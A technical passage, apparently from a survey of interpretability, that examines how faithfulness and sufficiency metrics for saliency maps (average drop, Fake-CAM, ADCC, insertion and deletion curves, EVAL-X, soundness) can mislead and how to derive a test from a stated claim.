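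Dabkowski and Gal report these averages for GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet:

| Source of the box | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.366 |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 |
| Gradient map | 0.451 |
| Their masking model | 0.318 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.284 |

The central box is the same for every picture, but it halves the score. Nearly all of this gain (0.693 of 0.721) comes from the smaller area. The rest comes from the network being slightly more confident when the centre of the picture fills its input.

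Dabkowski and Gal conclude that their boxes are about as interpretable as those drawn by people. The table is reasonable evidence for this, but it does not show that the marked pixels inside the boxes are sufficient. During training, they place the marked pixels on a blurred copy of the picture half of the time and on a random colour with added noise the other half. Scoring new pictures the same way would test the marked pixels more directly, and changing the fill at random would make it harder for a mask to exploit any one fill.

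### A map that marks everything

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced a variant of Grad-CAM along with two scores for comparing it with the original. They objected that agreement with boxes drawn by people need not reflect what drives the network's decision. Their alternative is to multiply each pixel by its value on the map and run the classifier on the result. If Y is the class score for the full image and O is the score for the product, then

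average drop = 100 × the mean of max(0, Y − O)/Y

average increase = 100 × the share of images for which O > Y

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop. Both scores are convenient because they need one extra run per image and no threshold or annotations. On ImageNet with VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.84% and an average increase of 17.05%, compared with 46.56% and 13.42% for Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took a smaller drop as a sign that the map includes more of what is relevant.

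A high-scoring map might just include more of the image, because neither formula accounts for the map's size. To show this, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a map called Fake-CAM in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. It is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0, so multiplying a photograph by it changes almost nothing. They compared it with real methods, including Score-CAM, which weights each of a network's feature maps by how much it raises the class score when used as a mask.

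| Map | Drop, VGG-16 | Increase, VGG-16 | Drop, ResNet-50 | Increase, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 0.38 | 47.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 32.99 | 24.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 12.82 | 40.63 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 8.61 | 46.00 |

Poppi and colleagues describe Fake-CAM's results as almost ideal on both scores. That is true of average drop, but its average increase is just under 50% out of a possible 100%, which is what we would expect if blanking an irrelevant corner raised or lowered the classifier's score roughly at random. They also write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on every network, but in their own figures Score-CAM has a higher average increase on two of the six. The average drop result is damaging even without these claims, because a map that contains no information about the classifier ranks first every time.

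The same weakness affects comparisons between real methods. Poppi and colleagues measure a map's complexity, roughly its average brightness. On VGG-16 it is 15.65% for Grad-CAM and 26.33% for Grad-CAM++, and on ResNet-50 it is 22.24% and 43.99%. Grad-CAM++ therefore lets through 1.7 to 2 times as much of the picture. Some of its advantage may come from choosing better pixels, but average drop doesn't measure how much.

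Fake-CAM also does well on what appears to be the crop-based score. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) reports a "saliency metric" for which lower values are better. On ResNet50, Fake-CAM scores 0.98, while the real methods score between 1.25 and 1.59. If this is Dabkowski and Gal's metric, the tightest box around Fake-CAM's map is the whole photograph, which therefore scores better than the crop from any real method in the comparison.

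### Repairs that change the property

Poppi and colleagues combine average drop with two other measures in a score called ADCC. It is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 minus complexity, and 1 minus average drop, all expressed as fractions. Coherency is the correlation between the map of the original image and the same method's map of the masked image, rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 100%, so its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100.

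The added terms catch Fake-CAM but bring in a new way to score well. Coherency is perfect for any map that never changes. Take a fixed disc in the centre of every picture, and suppose it lets through a quarter of the image and costs 30% of the confidence. Its ADCC would be

3 / (1/1 + 1/0.75 + 1/0.70) ≈ 0.80

The best real method on ResNet-50 scores 78.14 out of 100. The 30% is an assumption, but it isn't far-fetched for ImageNet, where a large object often sits in the centre. The disc would not explain any classifier, because it would be the same for all of them.

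Zhang and colleagues propose adding a score called average gain, which measures how much the confidence rises instead of how often. Blanking a corner rarely raises it by much, so Fake-CAM does badly:

| Map, on ResNet50 | Average drop | Average increase | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 56.7 | 26.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 |

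Opti-CAM is Zhang and colleagues' own method. For each image, it searches for the combination of feature maps that gives the class the highest output when used as a mask, which is very close to what average gain rewards. Its large lead shows that the optimisation works but is weak evidence that the maps are better explanations. Opti-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM on the insertion and deletion curves for this network, though Zhang and colleagues reply that those curves favour small, compact maps.

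Average gain also rewards something other than sufficiency. It rewards a map for raising the classifier's confidence above the original, whereas average drop rewards it for preserving that confidence. The washbasin region that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.757 earns a gain, although it fails the ε-sufficiency condition at a tolerance of 0.1. A map can still earn a high gain when it marks most of the image. If a photograph shows a cat with a dog behind it, a map that marks everything but the dog may raise the score for "cat" considerably, even though it marks the wallpaper as strongly as the cat's face.

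Another of their experiments is hard to interpret for a related reason. Using VGG16, they found an average drop of 67.2% when they kept only the box that people had drawn around the object, but only 44.0% when they hid the box and kept everything else. Taken at face value, these results mean that the background supports the class better than the object does. Networks do use context as well as the object, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but blanking everything outside a box also creates a very unusual picture. Boxes of the same kind got the best score in Dabkowski and Gal's table, where the surroundings were cropped out and the object enlarged. The networks and scores differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a region's apparent sufficiency depends heavily on whether the researcher blanks the surroundings or crops them out.

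Papers still differ on whether to include average drop and average increase. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out because of the flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified. *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on raising the resolution of a network's features, defines both, along with average gain and ADCC.

### A deletion curve that removes the worst pixels first

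Møller and colleagues train a network called Ra-NEM to rank pixels so that the area under the insertion curve is large and the area under the deletion curve is small. This is harder because improving one area does not automatically improve the other, as it would if the two areas always added up to one.

Their proof that the areas add up to one when both curves use the same fill depends on the unusual deletion curve mentioned earlier. Let T(k) be the k highest-ranked of d features, and s(T) the class score when only the features in T are visible. At step i, the curves are

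insertion: s(T(i))

deletion, as printed: 1 − s(T(d − i))

deletion, as usually defined: s(all features except T(i))

The printed formula removes the lowest-ranked features first and records how much of the score has been lost. This gives the insertion curve flipped horizontally and vertically, so the identity holds by construction. The paper is inconsistent about the order of removal. The sentence before the formula describes removing features in order of decreasing relevance, which would give the usual curve, while the introduction describes removing them in reverse order.

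For the earlier cat ranking (ears, nose, tail, paws, with black as the fill), the printed formula gives a third curve:

| Curve | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Deletion, as printed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Deletion, as usually defined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/8 |

The insertion area is one minus the printed deletion area, but not one minus the usual one. (These areas join the points with straight lines. Møller and colleagues instead average steps 1 to d, which makes even their own identity miss by 1/4 for the cat. With 50,176 pixels the error is at most 1/50,176.)

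With the usual curve, the two goals can conflict. Ranking the cues ears, tail, nose, paws breaks both routes after two removals, so the deletion area is 3/8, the lowest and best possible. But the same ranking completes a route only after three insertions, so the insertion area is also 3/8, which is the worst possible for that curve.

Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, as Xuan and colleagues do. For the cat, the usual curves give a difference of 0 for every ranking, so the score cannot distinguish between rankings. The printed formula gives 1/4 when the ranking starts with a sufficient pair and −1/4 when it doesn't, so that version of the score tests only sufficiency.

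So it matters which version produced their results. They call the difference faithfulness and compute it with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. Under the printed formula, this value must equal the average of the difference with zeros for both curves and the difference with blur for both. They report all three values for the ConvNeXt network.

| Method | Zeros for both | Blur for both | Average of the two | Reported faithfulness |
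|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.364 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.233 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.332 |

The last two columns should match but don't. If all the figures come from the same images, the evaluation probably used the usual deletion curve and the error is only in the theory. In that case, the average faithfulness scores across four networks, 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE, have the meaning readers would expect.

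Ra-NEM's training keeps the top k pixels for a random k and rewards a high score, so it trains only for sufficiency, and its one objective does not cover both curves. Only experiments can show whether the same pixels matter when removed, and the results on two networks are encouraging. To change ResNet50's prediction, an average of 16.8% of the input had to be set to zero for Ra-NEM, 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%.

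Møller and colleagues also prove that the best ranking for insertion yields the best region of every size, if the best region of each size contains the best region one feature smaller. They call this condition monotonicity, but a classifier can violate it even if showing more of the image never lowers the score. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 1 when the tail and paws are both visible, otherwise 0.6 when the ears are visible, and otherwise 0. The best single cue is the ears and the best pair is the tail and paws, so no ranking can give both. Møller and colleagues accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, and note that their method can be used without it.

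### When the choice of pixels reveals the label

Searching each picture separately for a region is slow. A faster approach is to train a selector, a network that chooses the important features of a picture, together with a predictor that labels the picture from only those features. If the predictor gives the right label, the selected features seem to be sufficient.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training the selector and predictor together lets the selector encode the prediction in its choice of features. Because the selector sees the whole picture, it can work out the label and pass it on. For example, it could keep one patch of wallpaper whenever the picture shows a cat and a different patch whenever it doesn't. The predictor learns what each patch means and is always right. The selected region is tiny and passes the retention test with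 that predictor, but it contains no evidence of a cat. This kind of leak may explain the five-pixel regions Bassan and colleagues found on handwritten digits.

Their repair, EVAL-X, replaces the jointly trained predictor with one that estimates the label from any subset of the input. Such a predictor has no reason to learn a private code, because it has to cope with subsets that no selector chose. In the cat example, suppose each cue is visible in half of all pictures, independently of the others:

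| What the selector keeps | Probability of "cat", jointly trained predictor | Probability of "cat", predictor for any subset |
|---|---|---|
| A wallpaper patch, kept only for cats | 1 | 7/16 |
| Visible ears, kept only for cats | 1 | 5/8 |
| Visible ears and nose | 1 | 1 |

The wallpaper tells the second predictor nothing, so it falls back on the share of all pictures that are labelled "cat", which is 7/16. The ears are harder to catch by eye because they are real evidence and look like a sensible explanation. But visible ears only raise the probability to 5/8, and the remaining certainty comes from knowing when the selector keeps them. In general, a selection gives nothing extra away if

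Pr(label | selected values, which features were selected) = Pr(label | selected values)

The first two rows of the table violate this condition. A region can violate it even if it is small or looks natural.

Jethani and colleagues show that EVAL-X can detect encoded predictions. Their REAL-X method uses the same kind of predictor to train a selector. They report advantages for REAL-X in quantitative tests and in an evaluation by radiologists.

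EVAL-X uses a predictor that approximates the process that generated the data, so it measures whether the selected values are evidence for the label in that data, not whether a particular classifier uses them. In the dataset where only polar bears appear with snow, a region showing snow and a region showing the bear could both score well, whichever of the two the classifier relies on.

### Masking before the classifier sees the picture

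Some researchers try to make sufficiency automatic by giving the classifier only a masked image, since whatever it received must have been enough for its answer. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier together. Noise with the same mean and spread as the image replaces the masked parts. The classifier labels both the masked and the original image, and the training objective adds up five penalties: for errors on each version, for masks that keep too much, for ragged masks, and for differences between the network's internal representations of the two versions.

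Accuracy drops only slightly on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-18 labels 70.22% of pictures correctly, compared with 69.76% for the new classifier on full pictures and 68.02% on masked ones. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes, where accuracy falls from 75.47% to 67.04% with masked pictures.

Formby and colleagues write that the masks show what is sufficient for the prediction and should not be taken as a complete account of the decision. In their words, the masks offer "a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier". The classifier may have used only a small part of that information. If a mask keeps a cat's ears, its nose and a strip of wallpaper, the guarantee covers all three, even if the wallpaper made no difference.

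A mask that hides nothing satisfies the same guarantee. When Formby and colleagues trained without the penalty for keeping too much, the masks were almost uniformly white, meaning they hid almost nothing, and accuracy on masked CIFAR-100 pictures rose from 67.19% to 74.92%. The guarantee is therefore less informative the more of the picture a mask keeps, and the penalty doesn't always stop masks from keeping too much. Many ultrasound scans have a large black background, and masking it was enough to meet the target. The masks often kept the whole central part of the scan.

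The guarantee is also weaker than the pictures suggest, because mask values can fall between 0 and 1, making each pixel a weighted mixture of the original and the noise. Where the mask has a value of 0.1, a tenth of the original signal remains, although a reader would see that area as hidden. The guarantee applies to the whole mixture, not to the bright region alone.

The mask generator sees the full picture and trains alongside the classifier, the arrangement Jethani and colleagues warn about. The classifier must also classify unmasked pictures with the same weights, which probably makes it harder for the generator to learn to encode the class in the mask, but does not rule this out. Formby and colleagues report no test for encoding. One test would be to give the masked pictures to a separately trained classifier that has learned to cope with noise in random places. If it did much worse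 than the original classifier, the masks might be encoding the class.

Their wording also switches between two claims. They describe causal explanations as identifying the features responsible for a prediction, then present sufficient masks as explanations of this kind. They take agreement between the masked and unmasked predictions as strong causal evidence that the highlighted region is sufficient. This inference is fair, but it doesn't show that the region was responsible for the full picture's label. The cat's ears and nose, for example, are sufficient but not necessary.

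### Support for the wrong class

The scores so far usually concern only the class the classifier predicted. But a search that finds pixels supporting "cat" may also find pixels supporting "dog" in the same photograph. If it finds both equally easily, passing the retention test is poor evidence that the photograph supports either class.

Soundness is the requirement that a map should not make a class look better supported than it is in the full picture. Its counterpart is completeness, which here means that the map recovers the support a class really has. (This is unrelated to Kelly and Chockler's complete explanations.) With Y as the class score for the full picture and O as the score for the masked one, both can be written as ratios:

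completeness = min(1, O/Y)

soundness = min(1, Y/O)

Ratios like these become unstable when the scores are close to zero, so in practice they need a floor. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a cat 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", and a program searches for a mask for each class.

| Class being explained | Full picture | Masked picture | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
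| Dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

A retention test alone would rate the map for "dog" above the map for "cat". Checking soundness as well would show that nearly all of the "dog" map's support came from the masking.

The more freely a program can choose individual pixels, the more easily it can create false evidence for a class. In Dabkowski and Gal's tabby cat example, a small change to the mask is enough to mislead the network. To prevent such effects, they penalise the squared difference between neighbouring values in the mask. This favours smooth shapes and leaves fewer ways to assemble a dog from scattered pixels of a cat. However, it may also exclude regions that really are sufficient, such as the scattered dots Carter and colleagues found.

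Another step in Dabkowski and Gal's training has a similar effect. In 30% of cases, they give the masking model a class that is not in the picture and reward it only for marking as little as possible. They added this step because the model had learned to ignore the requested class and always mark the main object. After training, it marks nothing when asked for an Irish setter in a picture without one. But the model may have learned what is in the picture instead of what the classifier responds to. If a classifier mistook a spaniel for an Irish setter, a user would want to see which pixels caused the mistake, and a model trained this way might mark nothing.

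Average gain rewards any increase over the original score, whereas soundness penalises it. The washbasin region, for example, earns a gain, but its soundness is only 0.79. Neither score is right in every case. If a dog is standing behind the cat, a map that isolates the dog will rightly raise the score for "dog" sharply. Low soundness can therefore mean either that the mask created the evidence or that it uncovered evidence that a more prominent object had outweighed. Repeating the test with other fills can help distinguish these cases, because support that comes from the mask's own edges and patterns is less likely to persist.

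## Why the measures disagree and how to choose among them

Two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when neither contains a mistake. Suppose an image of a cat has four cues, the ears (A), nose (B), tail (C) and paws (D). One saliency map ranks them A, B, C, D, and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Hidden cues are filled with black. The table gives the score for "cat" after each step.

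| Curve | Order | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | A, B, C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Insertion | A, C, B, D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Deletion | A, C, B, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Insertion prefers the first order and deletion prefers the second. (Joining the points with straight lines changes the values but not the reversal.)

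The scores differ only at step 2, where insertion shows {A, B} or {A, C} alone and deletion hides one of those pairs, so the disagreement comes entirely from the retention and removal tests. The ears and nose pass the retention test, and the ears and tail pass the removal test.

The choice of measure also affects conclusions about real systems. Pawar and colleagues compared the order in which the language model Claude Sonnet 5 listed its reasons with the measured influence of each reason. When they measured influence by necessity, the correlation was nearly the same for recommending advisors (0.571) and rating risky prompts (0.573). When they used sufficiency instead, it was much lower for recommending advisors (0.273) than for rating risky prompts (0.698).

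### Three choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. One case is enough, so rank-non-equivalent measures may disagree often or rarely.

Their example has four features and an original score of 20. Hiding the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and explanation infidelity, the average squared error when the map is used to predict how much the score will fall.

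| Top two features on the map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when only these are kept (lower is better) | Score lost when these are hidden (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different map first. The first map exactly predicts how far the score falls when each of the four features is hidden alone, yet keeping only its top two features retains just 1 point of the original 20. The classifier is monotonic, so the disagreement doesn't depend on odd behaviour like that in the ladybug example. In the cat example, hiding any one cue leaves the score unchanged, so when infidelity is measured by hiding one cue at a time, the best possible map gives every cue a value of zero.

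To show where such measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues divide each into three parts: which comparisons it makes, which model response counts as good, and how it combines the results.

| Measure | Comparisons | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the selected features alone | the score stays high | none needed |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the selected features | the score falls | none needed |
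| Insertion | a blurred copy with more and more top-ranked pixels restored | the score is high | average over the steps |
| Deletion | the image with more and more top-ranked pixels set to zero | the score is low | average over the steps |
| Explanation infidelity | random changes to the input | the score changes as the map predicts | average |

They rewrite eight published measures this way and require each rewritten version to rank all explanations exactly as the original does. Insertion belongs with sufficiency because both rate an explanation higher when the model's score is high given the features the explanation selects. Comprehensiveness belongs with the measures that rate an explanation higher when disturbing those features changes the model's score.

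All eight measures combine their results with an average or a correlation. None uses the worst case, so they can't test the strictest kind of sufficiency, in which the label must stay the same against every possible background. The scheme could include such a measure by taking the minimum instead of the average. The scheme does not cover ROAR, which retrains the model.

### The argument that faithfulness is incomplete

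Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" does not have a complete meaning until someone says what the explanation is for. Their argument has four steps:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is true.
2. Accuracy can be checked only against a definite claim.
3. A marked region or a heatmap does not fix its own claim. A region can mean "these features are enough" or "the prediction depends on these features". A heatmap can predict changes in the score, rank the features, or select the top few.
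4. The claim must therefore come from outside the explanation, and its purpose and use supply it.

The third step is the most important, and the cat example supports it. {A, B} correctly answers "what is enough?" but not "what would I have to cover?", and the picture of the region doesn't show which question it answers. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) had already argued that a formal definition of faithfulness must depend on the form of the explanation. The third step goes further, because even explanations of the same form can make different claims.

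The fourth step is weaker, because knowing how an explanation will be used may not determine which measure to choose. Shanklin and colleagues' own case study shows this. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice supports a reference profile close to the approval threshold, since applicants need to know where they fell short.

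Knowing an explanation's purpose does not settle how to treat factors that act together. In the credit example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present, as in the "A and B" rule. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail under the "A or B" rule, where both factors would be scored zero.

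Shanklin and colleagues consider two other explanations for the disagreement. People might disagree about what faithfulness is, or they might be measuring the same thing with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues reject the first because all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original input and on altered versions of it. This is weak evidence because their scheme only admits measures of this kind. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal calculations would not find their preferred measure among the eight. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure and explanation they studied.

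They reject measurement error as the cause of the disagreement because the rewritten versions reproduce each measure exactly, so the measures define different quantities. The cat reversal supports this because it involves no sampling or noise.

### How much of the disagreement is error

Earlier researchers often treated inconsistent scores as a fault in the measures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability tests from psychology. In their analogy, each saliency method is a test, each image is an examiner, and the measure produces the marks. They argue that a measure must be reliable to be valid, though reliability alone doesn't make it valid.

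They applied this to a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy, using four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. One measure was the average fall in the score as pixels are replaced in ranked order, starting with either the most or the least relevant. Another was the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the fall in the score when only that pixel is replaced.

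| Question | Statistic | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Does a measure rank the methods in the same order on every image? | Krippendorff's α | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Do the same images score well whichever method made the map? | average correlation | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Do two measures agree about maps from one method? | correlation | −0.22 to 0.77 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

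The order of removal also reversed the ranking of methods. With the mean colour as the fill, the method that multiplies the gradient by the input ranked first when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, it ranked last and the edge detector ranked first. Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to the fill. The edge detector gives low ranks to large areas of flat colour, and replacing these with the mean colour removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it.

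Low agreement between images does not necessarily mean the measure is wrong, though. Suppose one method always ranks the cat's face first and another always ranks the tail and paws first, and that half the photographs show only the face while the other half show only the tail and paws. A perfectly accurate deletion score will rate the first method better on half of the photographs and the second better on the rest, so α will be about 0. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that images vary in difficulty, but their test also gives a low score to a measure that correctly ranks methods differently on different images.

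Later work has kept the reliability test. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) argues that a consistent ranking makes it easier to pick a method for future images. That is a good reason to want a high α if you have to use one method for all images. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how the classifier is trained. This could reduce noise, but it wouldn't help us choose between retention and removal.

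Only one of the two kinds of disagreement would disappear if both measures were calculated exactly. Two researchers who estimate the same probability from different random fills disagree because of sampling error. More samples will bring their estimates closer together, but would not change the cat reversal.

Changing the fill can change the claim being tested or introduce measurement error. Tomsett and colleagues computed the same measure with mean colour and with random colours, and found correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 between the two versions. If the claim is "the score falls when this area is grey", the fill is part of the claim. If the claim is "the score falls when the model loses the information in this area", both fills test it imperfectly, and the difference between them is error. The work of Shanklin and colleagues is also compatible with both readings. Tomsett and colleagues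 concluded that their measures were not necessarily capturing the same concept, so their results support both explanations.

### When the most faithful explanation is useless

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether faithfulness is always worth optimising. The paper studies graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify things like molecules by passing information between connected points.

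An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the input changes the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes it. A strictly faithful explanation is both. For injective networks, which always keep different inputs distinct, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's classification is provably the whole graph. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, so it reveals nothing about the network.

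This requirement is too strict for the cat example. If the output is the label, no region is strictly faithful, because a sufficient region must contain a whole route, and we can always hide one of its cues without losing "cat". If the output is a score that shifts slightly whenever we hide any cue, only the whole picture is strictly faithful.

This result is consistent with Shanklin and colleagues' view. Strict faithfulness means that nothing outside the region affects the output even slightly, and few people who ask for an explanation want to know that. But the result is still a warning that a measure with a precise meaning can give its best score to an explanation that helps no one. Azzolin and colleagues note that people can settle for a smaller explanation that is faithful enough.

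They still see a role for faithfulness in modular networks, where one part selects a subgraph and another classifies it. Their theorem doesn't apply to these networks. When such a network is meant to ignore irrelevant differences between sources of data, they prove that selecting the right subgraph is not enough, because changes outside the subgraph can still alter the prediction unless it is also strictly sufficient.

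Changing a network to make its explanations more faithful can also have the opposite effect. Azzolin and colleagues changed a network called GSAT so that it gave irrelevant connections a weight of exactly zero. On one artificial dataset, its accuracy fell from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness score from 61 to 24. The same change raised the accuracy and faithfulness score of another network, RAGE, on all four datasets they tried.

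### What makes a measure wrong

Even if the use of an explanation decides what faithfulness means, a measure is wrong for a paper if it tests a different claim from the one the paper states. For example, a score for a rectangular crop tests whether everything in the rectangle is enough, so it is the wrong test for a claim about only the marked pixels inside it.

Potyka and colleagues give an example from lending. Suppose a model gives low scores to everyone in an ethnic group, and most people in the group have low incomes. A simpler model based only on income may predict the first model's decisions accurately. If we test an explanation by how well it predicts those decisions, "the model uses income" will pass, even though the model uses ethnicity. Passing the test is evidence that income predicts the decisions, but the explanation claims that the model uses income to make them.

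*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that when a graph network produces its own explanations, they can have nothing to do with how it reaches its label, and that most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

A measure can also be a poor choice even if it tests exactly what it claims to test. For example, Fake-CAM's near-perfect average drop is correct, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know which part of the image matters.

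Researchers could calculate several measures and then choose the claim that favours their method. The best protection is to state the claim and the test before comparing methods. Azzolin and colleagues scored the sufficiency of explanations from three graph networks in two ways, and the order changed. When they could replace the rest of the graph with parts of other graphs, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When they only removed connections, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. They warn that a bank could mislead its customers by reporting a score without saying which changes the test allowed.

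Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures instead of one. This is sensible if the measures test the same claim in different ways. If they test different claims, their results should be reported side by side and not averaged, because the average has no clear meaning.

### Comparing the scores with human judgement

People could also judge which measure is best. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared human ratings from their image benchmark with a faithfulness score based on sufficiency and necessity. The benchmark covers 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images from four datasets. The 24 raters were aged 19 to 37, lived in India and were trained beforehand. Five of them rated each explanation on six questions, using a five-point scale.

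For the faithfulness score, the researchers changed either the least or the most relevant pixels and recorded d, the average change in the model's confidence. They then calculated

sufficiency = e^(−d), when the least relevant pixels change

necessity = 1 − e^(−d), when the most relevant pixels change

They repeated this for regions of different sizes, kept the best value of each, and took the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the human ratings, followed by the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values.

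| Question | ROAD's fill | Black | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | 0.029, −0.047 | 0.111, 0.077 | 0.037, −0.036 | 0.036, −0.032 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.030, −0.044 | 0.108, 0.075 | 0.034, −0.037 | 0.034, −0.032 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.035, 0.003 | 0.079, 0.065 | 0.029, 0.005 | 0.027, 0.004 |
| Could most people understand it? | 0.033, −0.008 | 0.081, 0.062 | 0.030, −0.001 | 0.029, −0.001 |

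(The other two questions asked how much the explanation changed when the image changed.)

Even the largest correlation, 0.111, means that one quantity explains only about 1% of the variation in the other. For the first two questions, whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on the fill and the type of correlation used. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that human ratings and faithfulness scores measure different aspects of an explanation. We would expect this, since the raters could not see what the model was doing.

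We can't tell from the combined score whether people's judgements are closer to sufficiency or to necessity. The score also treats the two unequally, because confidence can change by at most 1, so sufficiency can't fall below 0.37, while necessity can fall to 0. If we change each region of the cat all at once, {A, C} scores 0.37 for sufficiency, 0.63 for necessity and 0.47 combined, while {A, B} scores 1, 0 and 0. A region that passes only the removal test therefore scores higher than one that passes only the retention test.

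The ratings correlated more strongly with other properties of the maps. On the first question, people tended to prefer maps that changed less when the researchers added noise to the image (correlations between −0.25 and −0.33 with a measure of how much the maps changed). They also slightly preferred maps spread over more of the image (a correlation of about −0.14 with sparseness). Minimal sufficient regions are small by design, so researchers looking for the explanations people like best would probably avoid them.

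### From a sentence to a test

Since neither reliability nor human preference can choose the claim, it is best to begin with the claim and work towards the measure:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could be false.
2. Say whether it must hold in one case, in most cases or in every case, and which cases count.
3. Decide whether it concerns the label or the score.
4. Choose a fill that matches the sentence.
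5. Look for a trivial explanation that also passes.

The claim "this region is why the scan was called positive" could mean that the region alone is enough for a positive result, that the result would have been negative without it, or that it contains all the evidence the classifier used. Suppose a radiologist wants to know whether the diagnosis depends on a lesion and not on, say, a scale marker at the edge of the scan. A retention test can't show this, because the lesion and the marker might each be sufficient for a positive result. A better claim for this purpose is "if this region had looked healthy, the classifier would have called the scan negative".

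A region can look healthy in many ways, so the claim needs a quantifier. "In at least 95% of plausible healthy versions" is probably strict enough to be useful and possible to test. If the label changes in all of 59 randomly generated versions, we can be 95% confident that the claim is true for that generator. The rest of the scan stays unchanged because the claim is about this patient.

"Called positive" refers to the label, so the label has to change. A large fall in the score is not enough. In the brain scans, hiding all the bleeding returned the score to its average, but that was still above 0.5, so the label stayed positive. The score is still worth reporting, because a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label but means very little.

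The sentence also rules out a black rectangle, which doesn't look like healthy tissue. A program that generates healthy tissue fits better, as long as it doesn't redraw the lesion. Two checks can show whether the generated tissue affects the classifier. Filling an area of the same shape in a healthy scan should leave the result negative, and filling healthy areas elsewhere in the patient's scan should leave it positive.

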